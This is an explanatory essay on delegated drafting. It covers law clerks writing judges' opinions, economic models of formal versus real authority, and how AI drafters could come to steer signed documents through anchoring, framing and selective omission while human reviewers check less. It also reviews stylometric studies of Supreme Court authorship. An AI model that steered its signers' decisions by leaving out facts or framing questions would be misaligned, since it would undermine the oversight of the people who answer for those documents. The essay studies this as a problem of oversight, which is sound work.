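# Nominal sign-off and real influence when professionals delegate drafting to AI

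## What does it mean to sign a document that someone else drafted?

In delegated drafting, one person (the *drafter*) writes a document and another (the *signer*) signs it. The signer is the professional whose signature gives the document its force and who answers for it afterwards. Courts, hospitals, police departments and law firms all work this way, though outsiders rarely notice. The practice has drawn new attention because AI systems can now do the drafting, and because readers can tell very little from a signature alone about how much the signer did. The human drafter scholars have studied most is the American law clerk, a lawyer, usually a recent graduate, who researches and drafts for a judge.

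### One appeal, from briefs to signature

In a fictional but ordinary case, a warehouse worker sued her employer for discrimination, lost in the trial court, and wants a federal court of appeals to reverse. The steps in the case are standard.

Court staff send the case to a panel of three judges. Each judge usually has a secretary and four law clerks, according to *The Management of Staff by Federal Court of Appeals Judges* (Gulati and Posner, 2016), which draws on interviews with 75 such judges. One clerk reads the briefs (each side's written arguments) and the record (the transcripts and exhibits from the trial court). The clerk then writes a bench memo, a summary that the judge will use at oral argument. *Peek Behind the Curtain* describes the chambers of Judge Callahan of the Ninth Circuit, who relies on her clerks to do this for each new calendar of cases.

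Most judges want a memo of only a page or two, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), covering how the case arose, the facts, the issues, the arguments, and anything the lawyers should clarify. Some judges also ask for a recommendation, while others don't want the clerk's views. Georgetown Law's *The Bench Memorandum* (2018), a guide for clerks, assumes the memo will include a recommendation and says it can show early. For example, a clerk may ask whether the trial court "correctly" dismissed the suit, and the judge can guess the recommendation from that wording.

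On some courts, one clerk's memo goes to all three judges on a panel. Mark Herrmann, a corporate lawyer writing for the legal news site Above the Law, objects that the whole panel then relies on one young person's analysis. He wants each chambers to prepare its own memo, even if each clerk has to write seven a month instead of two.

After argument the panel votes to affirm, and the judge takes on the opinion. Judge and clerk first talk through the structure, the reasoning and the result. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers* (2018) describes a good deal of back and forth after that, with an outline, the judge's comments, a draft, more comments, and perhaps a reading by a second clerk. The clerk imitates the judge's prose style, as most judges prefer, and verifies the citations. The judge edits, the other two judges send suggestions, and the opinion goes out under the judge's name.

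Lat (2016), in *How Should a Judge Be*, explains that Gulati and Posner call this kind of judge the "editing judge" and treat the arrangement as standard. Their other two types are the "authoring judge" and the "delegating judge". Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* puts the share of federal judges who delegate drafting as high as 95 percent, based on one study. But "editing" covers everything from a light polish to a rewrite, so the 95 percent estimate is weak evidence of who controls the outcome.

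The order of events probably matters more. In the worker's appeal, the judge settled on a result before the clerk drafted anything. With motions in the trial courts, the draft can come first. The Federal Judicial Center describes memos that recommend a ruling, and notes that some judges want a proposed order attached to carry it out. Those judges already have a finished document in front of them when they begin deciding. The public sees only a signed order, which looks the same either way.

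### Formal authority and real authority

The judge in the worker's appeal holds *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide. The Federal Judicial Center quotes a judge who pointed out that the President had commissioned the judge, not the clerk, and that "it was I who took the oath of office."

*Real authority* is effective control over a decision, whoever holds the right to make it. The judge who told the clerk to affirm, and on what ground, had both formal and real authority. If the judge had instead had no view of the case, skimmed the draft between hearings and signed it, the judge would have kept the formal authority, but the clerk would have had the real authority. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

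The number of edits a judge makes to a clerk's draft is a poor measure of the judge's real authority over it. A clerk ten months into the job may know the judge's thinking so well that the draft needs no changes. The judge is still in control, because they would have sent back a draft that reached the opposite conclusion. A judge can also rework every sentence of an opinion and still leave in a false statement of fact.

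What a signature means depends on what the signer would have done with a bad draft. *Nominal sign-off* is approval without enough scrutiny to change a wrong draft. *Meaningful approval* comes from someone able, informed and willing to reject the draft, whose review would change a wrong one. A judge who knows the record only through the clerk's account is poorly informed, at least about whatever the clerk left out. A judge with forty other motions due may be informed but unwilling to start again. When the draft is right, both kinds of approval produce the same document, so nominal sign-off can go on for years before anyone finds out.

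### What the signature certifies

A reader might take the judge's signature to mean that the judge wrote the text (authorship), agrees with the result (agreement), or has checked the reasons and the facts (verification). People tend to conflate these, but in practice one is often true without the others.

Lawyers have mostly, though uneasily, given up the idea that a signature means the signer wrote the document. *Law Clerks*, an essay on clerks and legal theory, asks why clerks cause so much more unease than presidential speechwriters. A plausible answer is that readers assume the reasons in a judicial opinion are the ones that moved the judge. If a clerk found those reasons after the judge had decided, the opinion is closer to an argument for the decision than an account of how the judge reached it.

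The person who writes a document may not agree with it. The Federal Judicial Center tells clerks who disagree with their judge to carry out instructions "with the utmost fidelity" anyway, so a judge may agree with an opinion that the clerk who wrote it thinks is wrong.

Verification is the easiest to lose. In *Sex, Lies, And Inadequate Supervision Of Law Clerks*, the law professor Josh Blackman told Lat about a mistake from his own clerkship. In a complicated commercial case, Blackman recommended that the judge resolve a novel legal issue that had been waived, meaning that a party had lost the right to rely on it. The opinion discussed the issue anyway. The losing side's lawyers spotted the problem, and the judge had Blackman take the discussion out. The judge had presumably agreed with the opinion but had not caught the error.

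Sometimes the signer delegates the checking too. A trial judge may announce a ruling in court and ask the winning side to write the order. A law clerk then usually reviews the draft in detail, confirming that it matches the ruling and that the losing side accepts the wording. The winner's lawyer drafts the order, the clerk verifies it, and the judge agrees to it and signs. This seems fine for a routine order. It is more worrying when the winner has also written the findings of fact, because the loser is entitled to a judge's view of the evidence and may be getting the opponent's.

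Professionals outside the courts also sign documents that others drafted. A nurse drafts a reply to a patient's message and the doctor sends it. A trainee radiologist writes up a scan and a senior one signs the report. At an insurer, a reviewer may prepare the letter refusing a claim for a medical director to approve. Police sergeants approve reports that patrol officers wrote. Junior lawyers write briefs that partners file, and in *Designated Hitters, Pinch Hitters, and Bat Boys*, Molloy (2019), a federal trial judge, compares chambers with long-serving clerks to a law firm with its partners and associates. An AI system can now take the drafter's place in all of these settings, and some judges have begun to use one too. The signer's formal position stays the same, but people need different things from the signature. A patient wants to know that the doctor checked the dose and probably doesn't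 care who wrote the message. A police report is different, because the officer signs as a witness. If software wrote the account from body-camera audio, authorship matters a great deal, because a court will treat the words as the officer's own memory.

### How clerks became drafters

Justice Horace Gray hired the Supreme Court's first law clerk, a new Harvard graduate named Thomas Russell, in 1882. Gray paid his clerks himself until Congress funded "stenographic clerks" in 1886, but their work went beyond stenography. *Judicial Assistants or Junior Judges* (Oldfather and Peppers, 2015) recounts that Gray's clerks debated the cases with him and prepared first drafts of opinions. Clerks have therefore drafted opinions since the job began, though over the following century more judges hired clerks and relied on them more heavily.

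The usual explanation is workload. Levy, in the *Yale Law Journal*, reports that each circuit judge had 73 appeals a year in 1950 and an average of 329 in recent times. Judge Ben Duniway told a federal commission in 1973 that things were quite different from when he joined the Ninth Circuit in 1961, when he had time to go back to the record, pull books off the shelf, and put his feet on the desk and think.

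Workload can't fully explain why judges delegate drafting, however. According to the A-Mark Foundation's *How Much Influence Do Supreme Court Law Clerks Wield* (2022), the Supreme Court issued 160 signed opinions in 1975 and 58 in its 2021 term, a fall from 4.4 per clerk to about 1.6. Petitions asking the Court to take a case roughly doubled, which used up some of the time this saved. Still, *USA Today* found in 1998 that eight of the nine justices routinely had clerks write the first drafts. Judges seem to use capable drafters once they have them, whether or not they have many opinions to write.

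The first public dispute about this came in the summer of 1957, when *U.S. News & World Report* asked whether clerks, some of them not yet admitted to practice, were influencing the Supreme Court's opinions. William Rehnquist, a young Phoenix lawyer who had clerked for Justice Robert Jackson, replied in the magazine a few months later. He wrote that most of his fellow clerks had been on the left and that he feared they were moving the Court in that direction. His complaint was narrower than its reputation suggests. Liptak (2008) points out in *Influence on the Supreme Court Bench Could Be an Inside Job* that Rehnquist was worried about the screening of petitions and ruled out clerk influence once the Court had agreed to hear a case.

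Other former clerks objected, with Justice Felix Frankfurter organising the response behind the scenes. Alexander Bickel, a Yale professor and former clerk, replied in the *New York Times* in 1958. Miller (2014), in *Law Clerks and Their Influence at the US Supreme Court*, reports that Bickel saw the charge as part of a wider ideological attack on the Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren and denied that clerks controlled anyone, but conceded that they carried new legal theories from the classroom to the Court. Rehnquist gave some ground and said that the dispute "must await a thorough, impartial study of the matter." His own clerkship offered evidence for both sides. He had tried to sway Jackson with a memo urging the Court to keep *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the precedent that permitted racial segregation, but Jackson still joined the unanimous decision against school segregation.

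In 1960 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn praised law clerks for bringing fresh thinking to ageing judges each year. In 1993 Anthony Kronman, also a legal scholar, blamed them for longer opinions full of footnotes and jargon, and he feared that judges were coming to admire that style. His complaint holds even if no clerk ever changed a vote, because it concerns the reasons given in opinions, which later courts have to follow.

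Plain mistakes have received less attention than politics. Molloy interviewed 26 federal trial-level judges about the "August Effect", his name for the trouble that arises each summer when new clerks replace experienced ones. All of them believed it was real, and one told him that clerks on short terms "are not worth a hoot because they have no wisdom." But Molloy chose only judges who had switched between short-term and long-term clerks, so they had views on the subject, and he collected impressions rather than counting errors. The yearly turnover is also interesting because the drafter changes while the signer stays the same.

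### The replacement question

Given that turnover, we could make the dispute about influence more precise by asking how often the signed result would change if the drafter were replaced by one with different leanings or errors.

Suppose two clerks would draft different outcomes in 20 of a judge's 100 files. If the judge signs whatever arrives, the signed outcome depends on the clerk in all 20, and in those files the drafter has the real authority. If the judge would reach the same outcome with either clerk every time, it depends on the clerk in none. If it depends on the clerk in 5, the judge's own thinking made the choice of clerk irrelevant in the other 15. We could also count the files in which the signed reasons depend on the clerk. That number would probably be higher, since a judge who is firm about who wins may still accept either clerk's reasons.

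This is a broader test than some scholars have used. Stephen Wasby, a political scientist whose work Oldfather and Peppers excerpt, describes the toughest standard for influence, under which the clerk must get the judge to do something the judge would not otherwise have done. Judge Goodwin, whose chambers Wasby studied, said that a clerk talked him out of his first inclination in about one case a year. In an earlier book on the Supreme Court, Todd Peppers used a similarly strict definition and concluded that the conditions for influence had rarely if ever existed there. Miller finds this too narrow and would also count persuasion and advice.

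Miller seems right about that, and Goodwin's files show why. In one drug case, unsure whether a car search had been lawful, he wrote to his clerk, "I'm at a crossroad here". A clerk who answered that note would not have changed Goodwin's mind, because he had not made it up. Yet a different clerk might have sent the case the other way, and Wasby accepts that the clerk's view can settle the matter in such situations. The replacement question therefore includes cases that a count of changed minds leaves out.

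No one can answer this question from a single file, because the worker's appeal produced only one draft, and we can't see what another clerk would have written. Researchers have to compare many cases, as political scientists have done with the justices' votes, or run experiments in which different people review different drafts of the same document.

The answer may also depend on the kind of replacement. Judges have views about who should win, so they resist a draft that leans the wrong way. They won't notice a waived issue or a misquoted deposition unless somebody checks the record. A judge who is almost immune to a clerk's politics could therefore still easily adopt the clerk's mistakes.

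## How can a drafter without authority affect the outcome?

Neither a law clerk nor an AI system can sign a court order, but either can determine what it says if the judge would find it too much work to reach the answer alone or to rewrite a draft that is slightly off. Economists and political scientists modelled both situations decades before AI systems could draft documents.

### When the signer doesn't know the answer

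*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a firm in which a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate looks into the options and proposes one. In delegated drafting, the signer is the boss, the drafter is the subordinate, and the possible rulings, letters or reports are the projects.

The signer decides how hard to investigate. More effort raises the probability, E, of learning the right answer, but each further increase in E is harder to achieve than the last. With probability 1 − E, the signer learns nothing. The drafter works out their own preferred answer with probability e and proposes it.

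A signer who knows the right answer imposes it, whatever the draft says. A signer who doesn't know can do nothing, pick an answer blind, or sign the draft. Picking blind is a bad idea because some of the options are disastrous. Doing nothing is worth zero. The draft is worth αB on average, where B is the value of the right answer to the signer and α (the "congruence" between the two people) is the share of that value the drafter's favourite answer delivers. Since α is above zero, the uninformed signer signs. Overall the signer gets:

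E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of the effort

The drafter has real authority when the signer doesn't know the answer, because signing is then the signer's best move. Nobody has deceived the signer, who may not be lazy either.

A drafter doesn't need an agenda to affect the outcome. If a draft is either right or worthless, α is the chance that it's right, so a careless clerk and a partisan one can have the same α.

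The signer raises E until (1 − αe)·B, the advantage of knowing the answer over relying on the drafter, equals the marginal disutility of effort. If the drafter always delivers something (e = 1) and the drafts are right 80 percent of the time, knowing the answer is worth an extra 0.2B. If they are right 95 percent of the time, it is worth 0.05B, so the signer has a quarter as much reason to investigate. Trust therefore moves real authority to the drafter, even when that trust is well founded.

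More files per signer have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole let the burden of effort depend on the boss's total effort across all subordinates. If the individual files are unchanged, the boss should put in the same total effort as before, so doubling the number of files halves E for each.

Deadlines also affect how much influence the drafter has. In one version of the model, the boss starts investigating only when the proposal arrives, and every day of delay costs money. The less time there is, the less thoroughly the boss investigates, and a boss who trusts the subordinate enough "rubber-stamps without even checking". A trial judge is in a similar position when she receives a memo with a proposed order attached before forming any view of the motion.

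### A thousand files

Suppose a signer approves 1,000 drafts a year and 5 percent of them, or 50, are wrong. With E = 0.3, the signer works out the right answer in 300 files. If the wrong drafts are spread evenly across the files, the signer corrects 15 and signs the other 35. If other duties cut E to 0.1, the signer corrects 5 and signs 45.

Few people would notice this change without auditing the files, since the careful signer issued 965 correct documents and the hurried one issued 955. But the drafter's real authority has grown from 700 files to 900. If two drafters would reach different outcomes in 200 of the 1,000 files, the choice of drafter determines the signed outcome in 140 of them when E is 0.3, and in 180 when E is 0.1.

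### Better drafts, less checking

If the drafts improve until only 2 percent are wrong, and E stays at 0.3, the signer issues 14 wrong documents instead of 35. But E probably won't stay at 0.3, because the gain from knowing the answer has dropped from 0.05B to 0.02B. How far E falls depends on what checking costs. With a simple cost curve, on which the marginal cost of E rises in proportion to E, the signer's effort falls in step with the error rate:

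| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | E | Corrected | Signed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.72 | 86 | 34 |
| 80 | 0.48 | 38 | 42 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 15 | 35 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 2 | 18 |

When the number of wrong drafts falls from 120 to 80, the number of wrong documents sent out rises from 34 to 42. The signer is still better off, because the time saved outweighs the harm the extra mistakes do to the signer, but a patient or litigant is exposed to those mistakes and saves no time.

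Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reaches a different total by treating checking as a search in which every further minute gives the same chance of finding an error not yet found. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and a missed one takes up 600 minutes later. A signer who knows the true error rate then signs about 0.85 percent of all drafts with errors still in them, whether 5 percent or 2 percent had errors before checking. Better drafts cut the checking time from about nine minutes a file to about four, but the signed documents improve only once the drafts are so good that the signer stops checking altogether. The constant 0.85 percent depends on this search pattern and varies under others.

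When drafts improve, the number of wrong documents signed may fall, rise or stay the same. But in each case, the signer catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. In Lijo's example, the share drops from 83 percent to 58 percent.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) add an AI system to Aghion and Tirole's model. The AI finds the organisation's best option with some probability, without effort. In the case closest to delegated drafting, a human makes the final decision and uses the AI's recommendation if they fail to work out an answer themselves. The better the AI is, the less effort the human makes, and the economists ask whether people might "fall asleep at the wheel".

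An example using the paper's formulas shows how an AI that only makes recommendations can leave an organisation worse off. Suppose the human's preferred option gives the organisation 90 percent of its maximum benefit, and the AI's preferred option gives the human 80 percent of theirs. Under the paper's simplest cost curve, a human working alone always finds an answer, so the organisation gets 90 percent. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the human finds an answer in only 60 percent of cases. The AI finds one in half of the remaining cases, and the organisation gets 74 percent overall. An employer in this position might sensibly choose no AI, or one whose recommendations the human dislikes enough to keep working. A sufficiently good AI reverses the result, and an employer with a perfect one would let it decide.

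Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows how good the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, drop that assumption. In their model, a worker with limited time chooses between putting more effort into each project and finishing more projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always raises total output. A worker who overrates the AI withdraws too much effort, and over some range output falls as the AI improves. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly.

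Overrating the drafter also lets many errors through in Lijo's example. A signer who thinks a 5 percent error rate is 0.5 percent has no reason to check anything, and signs all 50 wrong drafts. Lijo also tested this with an AI reviewer checking AI-written financial briefs. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. That result fits the model, but it comes from one AI reviewer with explicit instructions on costs and doesn't show how judges or doctors would behave.

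An employer could try to pay people to stay alert. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this gets more expensive as the AI improves, if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output. When the AI errs in one file in a hundred, a reviewer's effort can change the result in only that file, so the reward for a correct result must be very large to make the effort worthwhile. For simple payment schemes, the minimum payment doubles each time the AI's error rate halves. The result extends earlier work by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that a rational employer might accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

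It's unclear how far this applies to professionals. Judges aren't paid per correct ruling, and many signers check drafts out of duty or fear of embarrassment. But they still have limited time for checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI helps applicants submit three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### When rewriting isn't worth the trouble

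A drafter can also shift an outcome that the signer fully understands. The standard account is Romer and Rosenthal's (1978) *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, which was written with local school budgets in mind. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level fixed by law. The voters will therefore approve any budget that is at least as good for them as that fallback.

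Suppose spending can range from 0 to 100, and the typical voter wants 50 and dislikes too much and too little equally. If rejecting a proposal leaves spending at a fallback of 30, the voter will accept anything up to 70, so an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes 70. If the fallback is 10, the official can get 90. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more power the proposer has. A doctor with a waiting patient or a judge with an overdue motion has a poor fallback if they reject a draft.

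Unlike those voters, a signer can write an alternative. In *Bargaining and Opinion Assignment on the US Supreme Court*, Lax and Cameron (2007) argue that the author of a majority opinion has influence even though any justice may write a rival one. Writing a good opinion takes effort, so the other justices will accept a draft that differs somewhat from what they want, and the author can use that tolerance to move the opinion toward his or her own preference.

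For example, suppose a judge thinks a worker should get $50,000 in damages, but would accept an award up to $8,000 off to avoid rewriting the order and its reasons. The judge will sign anything from $42,000 to $58,000. A drafter who wants $70,000 does best to write $58,000, while one who wants $55,000 can write that amount. Replacing a stingy drafter with a generous one could raise the award by up to $16,000, even though the judge knows the case and has read every word.

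Lax and Cameron assume that a justice's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the justice's preferred rule, so small departures hardly matter. On that assumption, cutting the effort of rewriting to a quarter only halves the drafter's room for manoeuvre, from $8,000 to $4,000 in either direction. A signer can get a new draft from an AI system in seconds, which should reduce the drafter's influence, but the signer still has to decide what was wrong and read the new version.

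Good writing helps the drafter too. In Lax and Cameron's model, a clear and persuasive opinion guides later courts more reliably, so a justice who wants to replace it has to write something comparably good. A well-written draft can therefore win acceptance for a rule that the other justices like less. AI systems produce polished prose very easily, whether or not the substance is sound.

The agenda-setter model is best read as an upper limit on a drafter's influence, since it requires a drafter who knows how much the signer will accept and pushes exactly that far. Romer and Rosenthal assume the setter knows the voters' preferences. A clerk might learn a judge's tolerance over a year. An AI system with a slight bias and no strategy would still introduce that bias into every document where it stays within the signer's tolerance.

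### What the draft does to its reader

Aghion and Tirole mostly treat the signer's investigation as separate from the proposal. In practice, many signers investigate by reading the draft, and the draft can change what they conclude.

One way is *anchoring*, the pull of a first answer on someone who sees it before forming their own. The judge who would have said $50,000 unaided reads $58,000 in the draft and comes to think $54,000 is about right. The draft is now only $4,000 off, so the judge has even less reason to rewrite it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that human reviewers may likewise end up judging whether a claim fits the AI's framing instead of whether it's true. People adopt wrong suggestions at high rates, at least on hard questions. In one experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61 percent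 of participants did so.

The drafter also selects facts. In the warehouse worker's discrimination case, a draft might open with her three warnings for lateness and mention her good performance reviews in a footnote. Every statement is accurate, but the judge comes away thinking she is a bad employee. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) describes this kind of power in China's Tang dynasty court. Palace eunuchs first carried documents between the emperor and the officials. They later gained authority to put some reports ahead of others, and so decided which problems the emperor treated as urgent, often without falsifying anything. Niu argues that AI systems which retrieve, rank and summarise documents now occupy a similar position.

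*Framing* is the choice of which question the draft answers. If that question is whether the employer had a legitimate reason to dismiss the worker, the answer will probably be yes, since most employers can point to something. Asking whether the stated reason was the real one leads the judge to look at how the employer treated other people. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to this point: an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while managers still sign off.

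*Omission* is the hardest kind of influence to guard against. Suppose a coworker testified that two men with worse attendance kept their jobs, and the draft leaves this out. The judge could read the draft ten times and find no sign that anything was missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* makes the general point that a human check is "only as strong as the layer it can observe".

Omissions make the thousand-file example worse. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong drafts are wrong because they leave something out, and the signer reads only the drafts. If the signer catches 30 percent of the 30 drafts with visible errors, that is 9 drafts, and 41 wrong documents go out instead of 35. A signer who caught every visible error would still sign 20 wrong documents, because finding the omissions requires opening the record.

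Sometimes an opponent will point out what a draft omits. The worker's lawyer has a strong incentive to tell the court about the missing testimony, and *Behavioural feasible set* cites an older economic argument that competition between advocates, with a right of appeal for the loser, limits the selective use of information. A patient who receives a reply about their medication has no such advocate and may not know that the draft left out an interaction with another drug.

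### Where the models fail

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the signer learns either everything or nothing. In practice, signers learn part of the answer, and a close legal case may have no agreed right answer. The arithmetic therefore applies better to a wrong dose or an invented citation than to a contested judgment about damages.

The thousand-file example also assumes that the signer chooses files at random. An experienced signer will look harder at the risky ones. If the 300 investigated files contain half of the wrong drafts, the signer catches 25 errors instead of 15. This works only if the signer can tell which files are risky. According to the Wharton summary, Bastani and Cachon's research favours AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then focus their attention where it is needed.

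Another assumption is that the signer loses something when the result is wrong. Aghion and Tirole's boss loses the profit when a project goes badly, but a judge loses little from an error that nobody appeals, and an insurer's medical director may lose nothing from a wrongly refused claim. These signers would choose a lower E than the people affected would want, even if they understood the drafter's error rate perfectly.

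Aghion and Tirole's model may make uninformed signers look too helpless. They point out in a footnote that the boss's formal authority becomes useless only because a project the boss wouldn't have chosen is no worse than doing nothing. If some proposals would do real harm, an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides verifiable information that rules out the harmful ones. For example, a doctor who can't recheck every detail of a draft reply can refuse to sign it until it comes with the patient's current medication list.

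One argument for light checking also applies poorly to AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, human subordinates put in less effort when they expect the boss to overrule them, so a boss can gain by interfering less. Aghion and Tirole conclude that firms should overload their managers somewhat for this reason. An AI system doesn't reduce its effort because the signer rejected earlier drafts, so a signer has less to lose by checking its work closely.

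Finally, signers in the models choose their level of effort deliberately. The users in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) partly did this, adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. But some let their oversight lapse without noticing at the time. Such a signer could sincerely report an E of 0.3 when it was actually 0.1.

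## What does writing style reveal about who writes judges' opinions?

Aghion and Tirole's model explains how a drafter could gain real authority, but not how often this happens in court. Judges and clerks keep their drafts private, so researchers have looked for clerks' work in the finished opinions, which are public and, for the US Supreme Court, go back more than two centuries. They use *stylometry*, the statistical study of writing style to infer who wrote a text.

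### From word counts to a profile

Most of these studies count *function words*, common grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but". A judge deciding a pension dispute will write "pension" many times, which reveals the subject of the case but little about the judge. Every judge needs function words, and people use them at different rates, mostly without thinking about it. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted such words in the unsigned *Federalist Papers* and concluded that James Madison was a more likely author than Alexander Hamilton.

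Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions*, used 63 of the 70 function words on Mosteller and Wallace's list, leaving out those that are rare in the Court's opinions, such as "upon" and "shall". A text's profile lists each function word's share of the total words. If "of" appears 160 times in a 4,000-word opinion, its entry is 0.04. Rosenthal and Yoon also tried features such as sentence length and commas, but these barely improved the results.

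The profiles are enough to tell most justices apart. In *Judicial Ghostwriting* (2011), a companion article for lawyers, Rosenthal and Yoon compared every pair of the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005. For each pair, they set one opinion aside, had a computer learn from the others which words distinguished the two justices, and had it guess who had signed the missing opinion. Random guessing would be right half the time. The computer identified a justice's opinions at least 70 percent of the time in 68 of 72 comparisons, and more than 90 percent of the time in 30. It relied on small differences in word choice. Anthony Kennedy's opinions, for example, use "now" more than twice as often as Antonin Scalia's, and "such" less than half as often.

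A recognisable style doesn't mean that a justice wrote the opinions. A justice who never drafts anything can still have one if each year's clerks imitate the previous year's opinions.

### How much does one judge's style vary?

Rosenthal and Yoon looked for signs of clerks' writing by measuring how much the style of each justice's opinions varied. A justice who writes alone should use function words at similar rates from case to case, while those rates should vary more for a justice who signs the work of four clerks, with new clerks arriving each year.

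Their score compares the count of each word in each opinion with the count they would expect if the justice always used the word at the same rate:

score = sum of (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count, all divided by (number of function words × (number of opinions − 1))

This is a chi-squared statistic divided by its average value under pure chance, so a writer with perfectly constant habits should score about 1. Rosenthal and Yoon checked this on randomly generated text, which scored 1.005 on average.

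An example with two function words shows how it works. Suppose Judge A and Judge B have each signed two opinions of 1,000 words.

| | "of" | "but" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, first opinion | 45 | 7 | 948 |
| Judge A, second opinion | 35 | 5 | 960 |
| Judge B, first opinion | 50 | 4 | 946 |
| Judge B, second opinion | 30 | 8 | 962 |

Each judge used "of" 80 times and "but" 12 times across two opinions, so the expected counts for each opinion are 40 "of"s, 6 "but"s and 954 other words. Judge B's first opinion has 10 more "of"s than expected, which adds 10² ÷ 40 = 2.5 to the sum. The second has 10 fewer, which adds another 2.5. The "but"s add 1.33 and the other words 0.13, for a total of 6.47. Dividing by 2 (the number of function words times one less than the number of opinions) gives a score of 3.23. Judge A's score is 0.83. Chance alone would produce a score as high as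 Judge B's only about 4 percent of the time, so we might suspect that Judge B had help.

### Kennedy, Scalia and the clerks

Rosenthal and Yoon first applied the score to 1,112 majority opinions from 1991 to 2009. Court-watchers believed that Scalia wrote most of his own opinions and that Kennedy relied more on clerks. Kennedy had the highest score of the eight justices, 4.12, and Scalia had the lowest, 3.13. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Rosenthal and Yoon drew 1,000 random samples of 100 opinions for each justice and compared every Kennedy sample with every Scalia sample. The Kennedy sample was more variable in over 99.99 percent of the pairings.

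*Judicial Ghostwriting* extends this to the Court's whole history. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote his opinions in longhand and gave his clerks mostly minor tasks, has the lowest score of any justice, at 1.78. Sandra Day O'Connor has the highest since 1941, at 3.85. The Court as a whole scored 2.59 under Chief Justice Taft in the 1920s, 2.92 under Warren in the 1950s and 1960s, and 3.59 under Roberts from 2005 to 2009. Rosenthal and Yoon conclude that justices increasingly rely on clerks to write.

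Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two federal appeals judges reputed to write their own opinions, provide a check. Posner scored 2.60 and Easterbrook 2.42, lower than any justice then on the Court. Their scores also changed less from year to year than O'Connor's or Kennedy's, but partly because the two judges wrote far more opinions. Posner signed roughly 80 a year and O'Connor about 11, so one odd opinion could change O'Connor's annual score much more.

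Rosenthal and Yoon also tested whether adding authors raises the score. It rose when they mixed Thoreau's *Walden* with Mill's *On Liberty*, and for most combinations of novels. *War and Peace* was an exception because Tolstoy's style varied so much that adding other writers sometimes lowered the score. The effect was modest among the justices. Scalia, William Rehnquist and Stephen Breyer scored 3.13, 3.22 and 3.31 separately, and 3.46 when pooled. Kennedy's 4.12 is well above that pooled score, so something besides the number of writers must be raising his score.

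### The trouble with long opinions

One likely cause is length. If Judge B's two opinions were twice as long, with every word used at the same rate as before, the score would double from 3.23 to 6.47, though the style would be no more variable. Length affects every real writer's score, because no one's habits are perfectly constant. The same problem may have affected Rosenthal and Yoon's own tests. They cut *Walden* and *On Liberty* into 2,000-word pieces, which scored 2.26 and 1.80. They left Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in its much longer chapters, and it scored 3.00, though Darwin worked without clerks.

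The justices with high scores tend to write long opinions. As a rough correction, we can subtract the 1 that chance supplies and divide by the average length in thousands of words:

| Judge | Average words | Score | Excess per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 5,061 | 3.73 | 0.54 |
| O'Connor | 4,878 | 3.85 | 0.58 |
| Scalia | 4,317 | 3.08 | 0.48 |
| Rehnquist | 3,458 | 3.01 | 0.58 |
| Posner | 2,714 | 2.60 | 0.59 |
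| Easterbrook | 2,400 | 2.42 | 0.59 |

(The scores come from *Judicial Ghostwriting*, which covers each justice's whole tenure, so Kennedy's and Scalia's differ slightly from the earlier ones.)

After this correction, Kennedy still varies more than Scalia, but Posner and Easterbrook no longer stand out. The historical rise also disappears. The average opinion grew from 1,851 words under Taft to 4,261 under Roberts, while the corrected figure fell from 0.86 to 0.61. The correction is probably too strong, because some of the variation within a long opinion averages out. Still, the raw scores are weak evidence that clerks write more than they used to, and the comparison with Posner and Easterbrook does little to validate those scores.

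The results for Rehnquist are another problem. The statistics paper describes him and Scalia as justices who "apparently write their own opinions", but *Judicial Ghostwriting* reports that Rehnquist confirmed that his clerks did "the first draft of almost all cases", and that some were published "relatively unchanged". His score is the lowest of the nine justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005. John Paul Stevens, who had a reputation for drafting his own opinions, had the second-highest score in the statistics paper. Because the measure is wrong about both men, it is weak evidence of how much any individual justice delegated.

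Rosenthal and Yoon acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial. A low score could mean that the justice writes alone, edits clerks' drafts closely, or has clerks who are good mimics, possibilities they call "observationally equivalent". A high score is just as ambiguous. The subject of the case can raise it, since the word list includes "her", "his" and "was", and an opinion about a woman's dismissal will contain more "her"s than one about a river boundary. So can quotations, which bring in other people's prose. Some of the variation may also come from colleagues, because a justice holding together a bare majority may have to accept wording that the others ask for. The three highest scores belong to Kennedy, O'Connor and Byron White, all known as swing justices, whose votes often decided close cases.

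### New clerks every year

A better test would use the fact that most clerks leave after a year. If a justice delegates drafting, the style of that justice's opinions should change from year to year as the clerks change.

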